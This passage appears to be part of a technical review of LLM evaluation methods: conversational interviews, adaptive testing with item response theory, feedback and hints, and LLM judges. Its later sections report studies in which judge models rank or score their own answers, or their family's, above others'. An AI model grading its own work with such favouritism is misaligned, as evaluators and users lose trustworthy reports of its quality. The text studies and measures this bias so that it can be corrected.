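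### Problems with missing numbers

Part of the improvement on MATH comes from how GPT-4o rewrote the problems. Its instructions were to replace a value that the solution needs with an unknown. For example, a question about a cake that takes 1.5 cups of flour became one where it takes y cups.

In one interview that Kim and colleagues print in full, the rewritten problem is to find the product of three whole numbers from an expression with four unknown coefficients. With the original coefficients the product is 936, but without them the problem has no single numerical answer. Llama 3.1 70B's first response was a guess that all three numbers were 1. It later reached the right answer, and its response mentioned that the exact coefficients had helped, so the interviewer had evidently supplied them. Failure on the first attempt at such a problem is therefore weak evidence about mathematical skill,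 and later success may only show that the model has received the missing information.

The missing values may also have affected the reports. In its sample report on GPT-4o, the interviewer recommended better handling of "ambiguous or incomplete information", which could reflect either a weakness in GPT-4o or the missing values in the test.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they ran interviews on 316 reasoning questions from a collection called MINT without changing their wording. Over three attempts, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.753 to 0.858 and GPT-3.5's from 0.467 to 0.717. Models can therefore improve during an interview even when nothing is missing from the question.

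The interviewer also makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked 162 of GPT-4o's hints by hand and accepted 86% of them. In the rest, GPT-4o criticised things the model had got right, repeated an earlier hint, or insisted on the reference solution when another method was valid. With Llama 3.1 8B as the interviewer, 58% of the hints were acceptable. A model can get the same score for ignoring a bad hint as for ignoring a good one.

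### Protection against leaked questions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether interviews help when a target model has seen the benchmark in training. They fine-tuned several versions of a small model, OLMoE, some of them on the MATH test questions. For the versions trained on the test questions, the paper reports average scores of 0.69 on the original questions and 0.12 on the rewritten ones, although the four printed scores on the original questions average 0.73. The versions not trained on the test questions averaged 0.08 on the original questions and 0.05 on the rewritten ones.

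Rewriting shrank the unfair advantage from 0.61 to 0.07, but the contaminated versions still scored more than twice as high as the clean ones. Some of the shrinkage may be a floor effect, because almost every model fails a problem that is missing a necessary number, whether or not the model has memorised the original.

None of this gain comes from adaptivity, because GPT-4o rewrote the questions before the interviews began and the scores are based on the first attempt, before any hint. A fixed test set of the same rewritten questions would have given the same protection, at least until those questions leaked too.

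### Follow-ups as clues

A follow-up question written in advance may not fit the model's first answer. MT-Bench, an older test with two questions per conversation, in one case asks for four possible headlines and then for changes to the second one. DeepSeek-Math answered the first request with irrelevant code, so there was no second headline to change. An interviewer can respond to such an answer with a different question. When Kim and colleagues replaced the second question in each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations with one from their interviewer, the number of second questions that referred to the model's first answer rose from 27 to 54 for GPT-4o and to 44 for Qwen2.5-Math.

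Scores are hard to compare when the interviewer can ask its own question instead of the fixed second one. Qwen2.5-Math averaged 2.73 out of 10 on the fixed second questions and 4.9 on the interviewer's. Its ability had not changed, so the interviewer's questions must have suited it better.

Accuracy on follow-ups can be even more misleading as a measure of ability. After failing a MATH problem, GPT-4o answered 17% of the follow-ups correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 56%. GPT-4o probably scored lower because it fails only the harder problems, so its follow-ups are about harder material. Kim and colleagues rightly intend follow-ups to give insight into a model's behaviour, such as why it failed, and not to compare accuracy between models. For example, a follow-up can show a developer that a model misread a question it had the skill to solve, which a single score would not reveal.

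### JudgeAgent and its three levels

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, combined the interview with adaptive difficulty. Their system uses GPT-4.1 to write questions and assess the results.

1. Put three benchmark questions to the target model and score the answers.
2. Find related reading. The system has a network of terms, such as names of diseases, in which two terms are linked if they occur in the same text. It starts from a term in the benchmark questions, moves to related terms, and collects a passage at each step.
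3. Have GPT-4.1 write a new question and its answer from those passages. Easy questions ask for a fact, medium ones test understanding of a concept, and hard ones require several steps of reasoning.
4. Ask the question, score the answer, and set the difficulty of the next one. Stop after three new questions.
5. Have GPT-4.1 read all the questions, correct answers and model's answers, then write an assessment with advice for the target model.

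The retrieval step allows questions on material beyond GPT-4.1's knowledge and provides a source for each correct answer. However, the published procedure generates new questions using only the benchmark questions, the retrieved passages and the difficulty level, so the wording of the target model's answers isn't used to write the next question. Until the last step, JudgeAgent is more like an adaptive test with generated questions than an interview.

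The system sets the difficulty of the next question from the model's average score so far. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium and 2 if it is hard, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The average is the total points divided by the number of questions asked. The next question is easy if the average is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 and up to 1, and hard if it is above 1.

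Suppose a model answers three easy questions correctly. Its average is 1.0, so the next question is medium. The system recalculates the average after every answer, so one correct medium answer raises it to 4.5/4, or 1.125. Three would raise it to 7.5/6, or 1.25, but the switch to hard questions comes before then.

This average does not estimate ability. A model that answers six easy questions correctly averages 1.0, as does one that answers three of six hard questions correctly. An item response model would treat these results very differently, because getting half of the hard questions right suggests an ability close to their difficulty, while a perfect score on easy questions shows only that the model is probably above the easy level. The average also has no standard error, and it treats all questions with the same label as equally hard, although GPT-4.1 assigned the labels without using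 any trial answers.

For strong models, the rule can barely adjust the difficulty of the questions. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that Shi and colleagues used, has no difficulty labels, so each correct benchmark answer earns 1.5 points. A model that gets all three benchmark questions right starts with an average of 1.5, and its first new question is hard. If it misses that one, the average is still 1.125, so the second is hard too. The third can be medium only if the model missed both. Qwen3 answered 91.7% of the MedQA questions correctly, so about three-quarters of its interviews would start with three correct answers if its mistakes were spread at random.

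### What the advice achieved

Shi and colleagues checked the assessments indirectly by giving each target model the advice from its interview, asking it the benchmark questions again, and comparing its accuracy before and after. They repeated this with parts of the system removed. The table shows the percentage of MedQA questions answered correctly.

| Target model | Before advice | After advice | Without follow-ups | With randomly chosen passages | Without adaptive difficulty |
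| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 91.71 | 96.38 | 93.01 | 95.57 | 95.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.97 | 92.44 | 89.81 | 91.36 | 91.94 |
| GLM4-Flash | 80.09 | 92.82 | 86.50 | 88.60 | 89.68 |

The follow-ups contributed most to the improvement. When GPT-4.1 wrote its advice from the benchmark answers alone, Qwen3 kept 28% of its improvement, GLM4-Flash half and GPT-4.1 65%. For all three models, choosing passages at random reduced the improvement more than fixing the difficulty did, so the subject of a follow-up seems to matter more than its difficulty.

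The difficulty rule itself helped the two stronger models very little. Without it, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 each answered about six fewer of MedQA's 1,273 test questions correctly, a gap that could easily be noise. GLM4-Flash answered about 40 fewer correctly, which is consistent with a weaker model's average moving between the levels more often.

### Diagnosis, tutoring or a second try

Shi and colleagues take the rise in accuracy as evidence that JudgeAgent identified what each model lacked. But the advice may help any model, whatever its weaknesses, or the models may do better because they get another try.

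How much a second try helps depends on the scoring. Kim and colleagues retry only the questions a model got wrong, so a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each try would rise to 75% after one retry and 87.5% after two, even if the hints were useless. JudgeAgent asks every question again without indicating which answers were wrong and counts only the new answers, so the same model would stay at 50%. Random variation therefore can't explain JudgeAgent's results. With the advice, Qwen3 corrected its answers to 5.02% of the questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on only 0.35%. The second prompt could still help by making a model reason more carefully, an effect that simply repeating the question wouldn't reveal.

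Tutoring is much harder to rule out. When GPT-4.1 writes the advice, it has the correct answers and instructions to make sure the target model can answer "the same questions" correctly. It is not supposed to reveal the answers, but it can explain the exact distinction needed to answer a question. When GPT-4.1 was itself the target model, it improved by 7.5 points with advice from a copy of itself. The copy had no more medical knowledge than the target, so the extra knowledge must have come largely from the answer key and the retrieved passages.

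Shi and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the advice does more than give away answers. First, models still improved when the advice came from interviews about other questions on related topics. GLM4-Flash gained 7.13 points, compared with 9.07 from advice on the questions themselves, and GPT-4.1 gained 5.57, compared with 6.88. Second, in one example, GLM4-Flash missed a question about a closed abdominal injury, then missed every follow-up that combined such injuries with damage to the duodenum, part of the small intestine. After receiving advice that addressed that combination, it got the original question right.

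The worked case looks like real diagnosis. The transfer result fits diagnosis and tutoring equally well, because a good medical lesson would also help on related questions. The result without follow-ups also fits both, because removing the follow-ups took away information about the model's mistakes as well as three more questions with correct answers, all drawn from relevant textbook passages.

Better controls could separate the explanations. Each control in the table below changes what a target model receives before it answers the same questions again.

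| Given to the model | What it adds to the row above |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, in a fresh conversation | (starting point) |
| A general instruction to think carefully | Extra effort |
| Advice written without seeing any model's answers | Teaching material |
| Advice from its own interview | Diagnosis of its particular mistakes |

If the last two rows gave similar results, the interviewer would have learned nothing useful about the individual model. An evaluator could also swap the advice between two models that had made different mistakes. Each model should improve more with the advice written for it than with the other's. Another option is to skip the tutoring and ask the interviewer to predict which new questions the model will miss.

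### What controlled experiments show about feedback

Research on feedback has used controls of this kind, with mixed results. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, they told the model only that it was wrong in some runs, and in others they added a detailed explanation from a model that had the answer key. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, Llama 4 Maverick reached 85.9% without explanations and 96.5% with them. Explanations helped more on AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, where a model can't find the answer by eliminating options. Scores there were about 47% without explanations and 73% with them.

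Telling a model only that its answer was wrong and asking it to try again doesn't always help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models gained only 2.45% on average from this kind of retry.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, also tested misleading feedback. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, 167 difficult theorems to prove and used a program to check each proof. In every version of the test, the model had four attempts per theorem.

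| Shown to the model | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| Only an instruction to produce a correct proof | 45 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 |
| Its failed proof and an error message from another theorem | 26 |
| Its failed proof and the correct error message | 40 |

The correct error message helped the model a lot, and more than a message about the wrong theorem did, so the model was using the message's content. But fresh attempts without feedback did at least as well. Seeing its failed proof led the model to copy it, and the feedback helped mostly by undoing that harm. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 34 theorems with fresh attempts but only 12 when shown its failed proof and the correct message.

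In an interview, a model's failed answers normally stay in the conversation. After two wrong attempts and two hints, the model might fail a problem that it could solve in a new conversation. The interviewer would then be wrong to record the failure as a gap in knowledge.

Interviews also need a control for the number of questions, since three well-chosen follow-ups may be informative only because they add questions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of people, includes one. An LLM asked each participant three to five follow-ups based on their answers, and one group also answered four fixed follow-ups. JudgeAgent's results have no such control. The version without follow-ups asked fewer questions, so comparing against it can't show whether three related questions from a fixed list would have worked as well.

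### Knowledge, hints and conversation

An interview score reflects at least three abilities: knowledge of the subject, use of hints, and keeping track of a conversation. The first answer to a complete question depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning, but every later answer depends on all three abilities.

The MINT interviews show how widely these abilities can differ. Five of the six models, from GPT-4o to the much weaker DeepSeek-Math, solved between 41% and 47% of their first-attempt failures by the third attempt, but Qwen2.5-Math solved only 16%. Its MT-Bench score also fell from 4.91 on the first question to 2.73 on the second, so its trouble may have been with conversation more than with reasoning.

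Stronger models can also lose accuracy over a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) turned ordinary benchmark questions into conversations in which the user changes the request several times. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of the mathematics problems when they were asked as single questions and 80.5% after six changes.

Hints can also hide differences in what models can do alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model and a small one revised flawed answers. Without feedback, the large model fixed 70% of the problems and the small one 26%. With feedback, they fixed 89% and 53%. The gap narrowed from 44 points to 36, although neither model's unaided ability had improved.

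The choice between these scores depends on the evaluation's purpose. Part of a coding assistant's job is to succeed after a programmer corrects it, and an interview measures this more directly than separate questions do. But if the evaluator wants to establish what a model knows or could do without help, the hints contaminate the result. An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting success on the first attempt separately from success after each hint.

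An interviewer can also reveal too much of the answer. Kim and colleagues' interviewer had the reference solution and instructions not to disclose it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues added a filter that removes the final answer from a hint but leaves the intermediate steps. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a safer design, used in chat-based exams for students. The model that talks to the student receives only guidance about what to ask next. A second model, hidden from the student, tracks progress against a marking scheme and decides when to move on. After reviewing their transcripts, Challen and Zilles also saw a need to ensure that grading credits only the student's ideas, not the interviewer's. The same rule would suit AI systems, which can easily repeat a hint in different words.

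### Why linked answers exaggerate precision

Ordinary benchmarks come close to the local independence that item response theory assumes, meaning that a model's answers to different questions are unrelated once its ability is accounted for. Li and colleagues checked this for their adaptive test, ATLAS, by correlating the residuals for pairs of questions. The average correlation between two HellaSwag questions was 0.004, and only about 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20.

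An interview breaks the assumption. A hint about one question may help with the next, and a model that misunderstands a topic may miss every follow-up about it. The interviewer also chooses each follow-up based on the earlier answer. Sending each follow-up in a fresh conversation, as Bai and colleagues did, stops hints from carrying over, but the questions still share a topic.

The cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each interview has m questions, all with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success, and that any two answers within an interview have a correlation of ρ once ability is fixed. The total information is then

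I = 0.25 × N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of questions in all the interviews together. With ten interviews of six questions each, the usual formula counts 60 independent answers and gives a standard error of 0.26. The table shows the true value.

| Correlation within an interview | Equivalent independent questions | True standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.32 |
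| 0.3 | 24 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.63 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 wastes a third of the questions. An adaptive test that ignores this correlation would overestimate its precision and stop before reaching its target.

Tests for people have long had this problem when several questions are about one reading passage. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* explains that ignoring the links between such questions also distorts their estimated discrimination. One remedy is to add a term to the response model for how well a particular person happens to do on a particular passage. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* describes another, which is to treat the whole group of questions as a single item with several possible scores.

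The single-item approach suits interviews well. An exchange with up to two hints could score 3 if the model succeeds without help, 2 after one hint, 1 after two hints and 0 if it never succeeds. A standard model for such scores is

P(score ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − bₖ))

where bₖ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of scoring at least k. The estimate then counts each exchange once, however long the conversation was, and success without help still counts for more than success with it. The details of who said what no longer need to be independent of each other. Different exchanges still do, so they should cover different topics.

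Kim and colleagues' results cast doubt on this model's assumption that a single ability explains success at every stage. If that were true, the ratio between two models' odds of success on a given problem would be the same before and after the hints. Averaged over all the MATH problems, GPT-4o's odds were about nine times GPT-3.5's at the first attempt but only 3.3 times by the third. Averaging over problems of different difficulty makes these ratios approximate, and the missing numbers may have distorted the first-attempt results. But the ratio also fell from 3.5 to 2.4 on MINT, where the questions were complete. Using hints seems to be partly a separate ability, so a single score for the whole exchange will favour models that are good at it.

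Scoring whole exchanges also requires calibration. The values of bₖ depend on how helpful the hints are, so an interviewer that writes new hints for every model changes the item each time. An evaluator could fix this by writing the hints for each question in advance and giving them to every model in the same order. The interviewer could then improvise only after the scored part, when its follow-up questions no longer affect the ability estimate.

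## When the examiner also grades

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key or run tests on a software repair, but a free-text answer has to be read and judged, and an LLM examiner often does this too. Researchers call a language model that scores another model's answers an LLM judge. In JudgeAgent, GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the models being tested.

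One worry is that an adaptive test makes a judge's mistakes worse. The argument has four steps:

1. An LLM judge sometimes gives the wrong score.
2. The ability estimate treats every score as correct, so the mistake enters the estimate.
3. The estimate determines the next question.
4. A mistake therefore leads to badly chosen questions as well as a wrong score, and the error grows as the test goes on.

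The first three steps are sound, but the fourth leaves out how an adaptive test corrects itself. If a judge wrongly passes an answer, the estimate of the target model's ability rises and the next question is harder. The model is then more likely to fail, and a failure brings the estimate back down.

### A judge that is too generous

A calculation shows how far this correction goes. It is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Suppose that every item has a discrimination of 1 and that the estimator ignores grading errors. The judge passes every correct answer, but it also passes a share e of the wrong ones. A target model that answers correctly with probability P then gets credit with probability

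P + e(1 − P)

A long adaptive test settles at the difficulty where the model gets credit half the time. If the examiner gives credit for 10% of wrong answers (e = 0.1), this happens when the model has a 44.4% chance of answering correctly, which means that the items' difficulty is 0.22 units above the model's true ability. The ability estimate is therefore 0.22 units too high, whatever the true ability. For other values of e, the error is −ln(1 − 2e).

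The table compares this with two fixed tests that use the same judge and estimator, and shows how much each test overestimates the model.

| True ability | Adaptive test | Fixed test, all items at difficulty 0 | Fixed test, equal numbers of items at −2, 0 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

On a fixed test, weak models benefit most from a generous judge because they give the most wrong answers. On an adaptive test, every model gets about the same share of answers wrong, so the judge raises all their ability estimates by about the same amount. The adaptive test is much more accurate than the fixed tests for weak models and somewhat less accurate for strong ones. The shift cancels out when an evaluator compares two models on the adaptive test. On the fixed test with all items at difficulty 0, models with abilities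 of −2 and 2 would appear 3.46 units apart instead of 4.

A judge may also make mistakes in both directions. If it fails 10% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, the mistakes cancel out on items the model has an even chance of getting right, so the adaptive estimate doesn't shift. But each answer carries only 64% of the usual information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 70 items instead of 45. An estimator that ignores grading errors will still report 0.3 after 45 items, when the true standard error is at least 0.37. On the fixed test with all items at difficulty 0, the same judge's mistakes would lower the estimate for a model with an ability of 2 by 0.58 units and raise the estimate for one with an ability of −2 by the same amount.

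### Where adaptive choice does harm

The adaptive test loses its advantage if the judge passes many wrong answers. The test's error is 0.51 when the judge passes 20% of wrong answers and 1.61 when it passes 40%. For a model of average ability, the corresponding errors on the fixed test at difficulty 0 would be 0.41 and 0.85. If the judge passes half of all wrong answers, the adaptive test's estimate climbs until the item bank runs out of harder questions.

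Choosing questions adaptively can also distort comparisons if the judge passes a larger share of wrong answers on hard questions, where it may fail to distinguish plausible wrong answers from right ones. Suppose it passes 5% of wrong answers to easy questions and 20% of wrong answers to hard ones. An adaptive test would overestimate a weak model by 0.11 and a strong one by 0.51, exaggerating the gap between them by 0.4. A fixed test would tend to shrink the gap, because the weak model gives more wrong answers to the hard questions.

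A single grading mistake affects a short test more than a long one. With a discrimination of 1, one wrong grade moves the final estimate by roughly the square of its standard error. The shift is 0.09 when the standard error is 0.3, but 0.36 when the standard error is 0.6, as it would be after about 11 well-matched items.

Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that when able students make early mistakes in an adaptive test, their ability estimates can end up considerably too low, even after 45 items. The typical sign is an estimate that drops at first and then climbs until the test ends. Lucky early successes distort a weak student's estimate less. One likely reason is that the scoring in many of these tests allows for guessing, so an unexpected success may be treated as luck, while an unexpected failure on an easy question counts as strong evidence of low ability.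 A judge that wrongly fails a strong model's first few answers could have the same effect. An evaluator can reduce the risk by having a second judge check the early grades and by continuing the test while the estimate is still climbing.

Selecting items with the Fisher formula tends to favor those whose discrimination has been overestimated. Fink, König and Frey (2025) explain in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* that large calibration errors therefore make ability estimates less accurate, especially at extreme abilities. The formula does not similarly favor questions that a judge grades too generously.

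### Correcting for a known error rate

An estimator can allow for grading errors if someone has measured how often they occur. *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores* (Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for school tests in which software grades written answers. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, avoided the problem in 2018 by choosing each student's next questions based only on their answers to closed-format questions. People graded the written answers later, and those grades counted towards the final score.

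The method treats the human grade as the truth and adds the software's two error rates to the response model:

P(credit) = f + (1 − f − m)P

where f is the share of wrong answers that the software passes, m is the share of correct answers that it fails, and P is the usual chance of a correct answer. In the illustration of the generous judge, f is 10% and m is 0. The estimator would then expect the model to get credit for 55% of well-matched items instead of 50%, and the shift of 0.22 would disappear. Some information is still lost, so a standard error of 0.3 takes 55 items instead of 45.

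The correction depends on how accurately people have measured f and m. If they check 100 wrong answers and find that the judge passed 10 of them, the estimate of f has a standard error of 3 percentage points. This adds about 0.08 of uncertainty to the ability estimate, which is small compared with 0.3.

Bengs and colleagues also tried a version in which the error rates vary with ability. Neither version lets the error rates depend on which model wrote the answer, and that dependence is the main danger when the judge is a language model. If a judge passes 10% of wrong answers from its own family of models and none from other families, an adaptive test overestimates the ability of every model in the judge's family by 0.22 units.

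### Three models that ranked themselves first

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and grade a translation test. The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which all have relatively little text for a model to learn from. Each model wrote 200 passages per language. All three models translated every passage, and the model that wrote a passage graded its translations. The table shows each model's average rank on each test, where lower is better.

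| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first in its own test. Claude did best of all in its own test and worst in the other two.

The researchers measured self-bias as the difference between a model's rank in its own test and its average rank in the other two. It was 0.26 places for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude. To find out how much of the bias came from writing the test, they replaced the models' grading with an independent program that scores translations. The bias fell to 0.12 for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. GPT-4.1's advantage therefore came mostly from the passages it wrote, and Claude's mostly from its grading.

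These figures probably overstate the favouritism because the other two tests are biased too. When GPT-4.1 places itself higher in its own test, it pushes Claude lower, which makes Claude's placement of itself look more inflated by comparison. If all three models favour themselves equally, a third of the measured bias comes from the other two tests.

The writing bias seems to come from repetitive text. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's passages repeated phrases heavily, and Gemini translated its own repetitive passages better than the other models did. When Xu and colleagues kept the 50 most varied of 200 passages instead of a random 50, the writing bias fell from 0.21 to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, so most of it remained.

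Language makes a larger difference. When the models wrote and graded ordinary chat prompts in English, Gemini and Claude hardly favoured themselves, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by 0.21 places, about as much as in Bemba. Xu and colleagues' description of self-bias as near zero in English and Korean fits only two of their three models.

### When the answer key has the same mistakes

Replacing a judge with an answer key doesn't help much if a language model wrote the key. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, and compared this ratio with the one on benchmarks made by people.

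By this measure, generator self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scores 60%, a bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

To find its sources, the researchers then had each model write a new answer key for the human-made questions, paraphrase those questions, or supply the questions while a stronger model provided the answers.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
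| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers in the key account for most of the bias, although the sources of bias add up to more than the total and so must overlap. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test and gets credit for it, while a model that answers correctly loses the mark. In mathematics, about 12% of the answers in the original keys were wrong.

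Silencer, Yuan and colleagues' remedy, uses several models to write questions. The models share topic ideas, paraphrase each other's questions and compare answers before settling the answer key. Silencer then combines their questions into one test, giving more weight to models whose questions give results that agree with the combined test. Across all experiments, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens.

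In one mathematics experiment, most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing questions written by different models. Sharing topics, paraphrasing and correcting the answer keys lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple mixing then lowered it to 0.022, and weighting lowered it further to 0.014. An evaluator could therefore get most of the benefit by having several models write equal shares of the test.

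Mixing questions from several models spreads the advantage among them but doesn't remove it. A target model that wrote a seventh of the questions still has an advantage on that seventh over a model that wrote none. Mixing also can't correct a mistake that all the writers make, because their answers would agree.

### Favouritism or better answers?

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator can confuse the two. The study used four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measured family preference, a judge's tendency to favour related models.

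A judge may support its own model family more often than others because that family's answers are better, so the difference in support rates does not isolate favouritism. Across the four families, this difference correlated at 0.95 with answer quality. It suggested that the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and that the Yi judge showed no favouritism, but Qwen had the best answers and Yi the worst.

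Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and compared the judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. Qwen's received 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Both judges favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points, and the average preference across all four judges was 6.7 points. The estimate held up when the researchers accounted for human readers' preferences.

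*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to medical answers from newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without model names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The table shows five of the eight models, with ranks (1 is best) calculated from the published win rates and differences.

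| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked itself first or second, while the other judges ranked it in the middle. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above the other judges' ranking by a smaller margin, but the margin could hardly have been larger, because they already ranked it second on average. The 0.97 figure therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is a fairer judge than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

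The other judges' favouritism inflates the differences here too, but only by about an eighth, because there are eight models instead of three. A larger problem is that the only measure of quality is the opinion of other language models. Ansari and colleagues published before the doctors' review was complete, so doctors might agree with GPT-5.6 Sol about some of its answers.

A judge can also favour its own answers without scoring them generously. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them above 94% of the competing answers because it graded those even more strictly. An evaluator who looked only at the scores it gave its own answers would conclude that it was biased against them.

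Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate quality, strictness and favouritism in one equation, with human scores as the measure of quality. In simplified form:

judge's score = s + h × human score + g (if the answer is its own) + k (if it comes from a related model)

Here s is how generously the judge scores overall, h is how closely its scores follow the human scores, g is the extra points it gives its own answers, and k is the extra points it gives answers from related models. The researchers fitted this to nine judges' scores for 5,364 answers, each of which three people had also rated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

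Self-preference raised scores only slightly, but the models' scores were also close together. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the amount that self-preference added.

An evaluator can subtract g and k from later scores, as long as the new questions and answers resemble the old ones. The method also assumes that a judge's other preferences match people's. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the equation counts this as self-preference. A target model that writes short answers loses points whether or not that label is right.

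### Hiding the author

Evaluators usually remove the models' names before grading. Ansari and colleagues tested this precaution by showing the names for 200 of their questions. The average self-preference was 1.15 positions with the names and 1.24 without them, so hiding the names didn't reduce it. Removing the grading criteria didn't help either.

More explicit labels do affect judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The models wrote no text, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

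Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also scored them highly.

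In a second experiment, the judges saw selections labelled either as their own or as another model's. They scored selections 0.43 points higher when the label said "own", regardless of which model had made them. With research proposals, the "own" label also raised the overall score, by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered the score for feasibility.

The two studies used different labels, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ansari and colleagues showed the judge eight model names, and a model may not know which name is its own. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that an answer was its own. A grading system should therefore leave out any sign that the judge wrote an answer, and should grade in a new conversation if the judge helped write anything earlier.

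The studies also suggest that style contributes to self-preference when there are no labels. Self-preference was strong for written medical answers and absent for selections from a shared list. Awuni and colleagues found that each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in a related model's answer as in an unrelated model's. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the same training could make a judge both predict a text more easily and rate it higher.

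If style is the cause, a third model could rewrite the answers before the judge sees them. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for test passages, but warn that the rewriting model may add its own bias. The rewriting model could also correct or introduce a mistake, and the judge would then be grading a different answer.

### Panels of judges

When the judges come from several model families, no single judge's preference dominates. If one of four judges is related to a target model and supports it 6.7 points too often, the panel's average support rises by only 1.7 points. Leaving out the related judge removes this remaining bias, but then each target model has a different panel, and the evaluator has to correct for how strict each panel is.

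The choice of judges on a panel can change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of all four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two competing models, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of this, because removing one family from the balanced panel also changed up to 13.4% of the results.

Many judgments also depended on the order of the answers. Reversing the order changed the judges' choice 55% of the time, and the Gemma judge's choice 79% of the time. Asking in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes this effect, but it doubles the number of judgments needed and leaves many pairs undecided. Newer judges may be less sensitive to order.

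A panel can't remove a bias that its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three LLM judges and 151 people rated the behaviour of 25 models. No judge rated a model from its own developer. The judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. A panel can therefore rely on length more than people do, even when no judge rates its own developer's models. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, a medical answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher.

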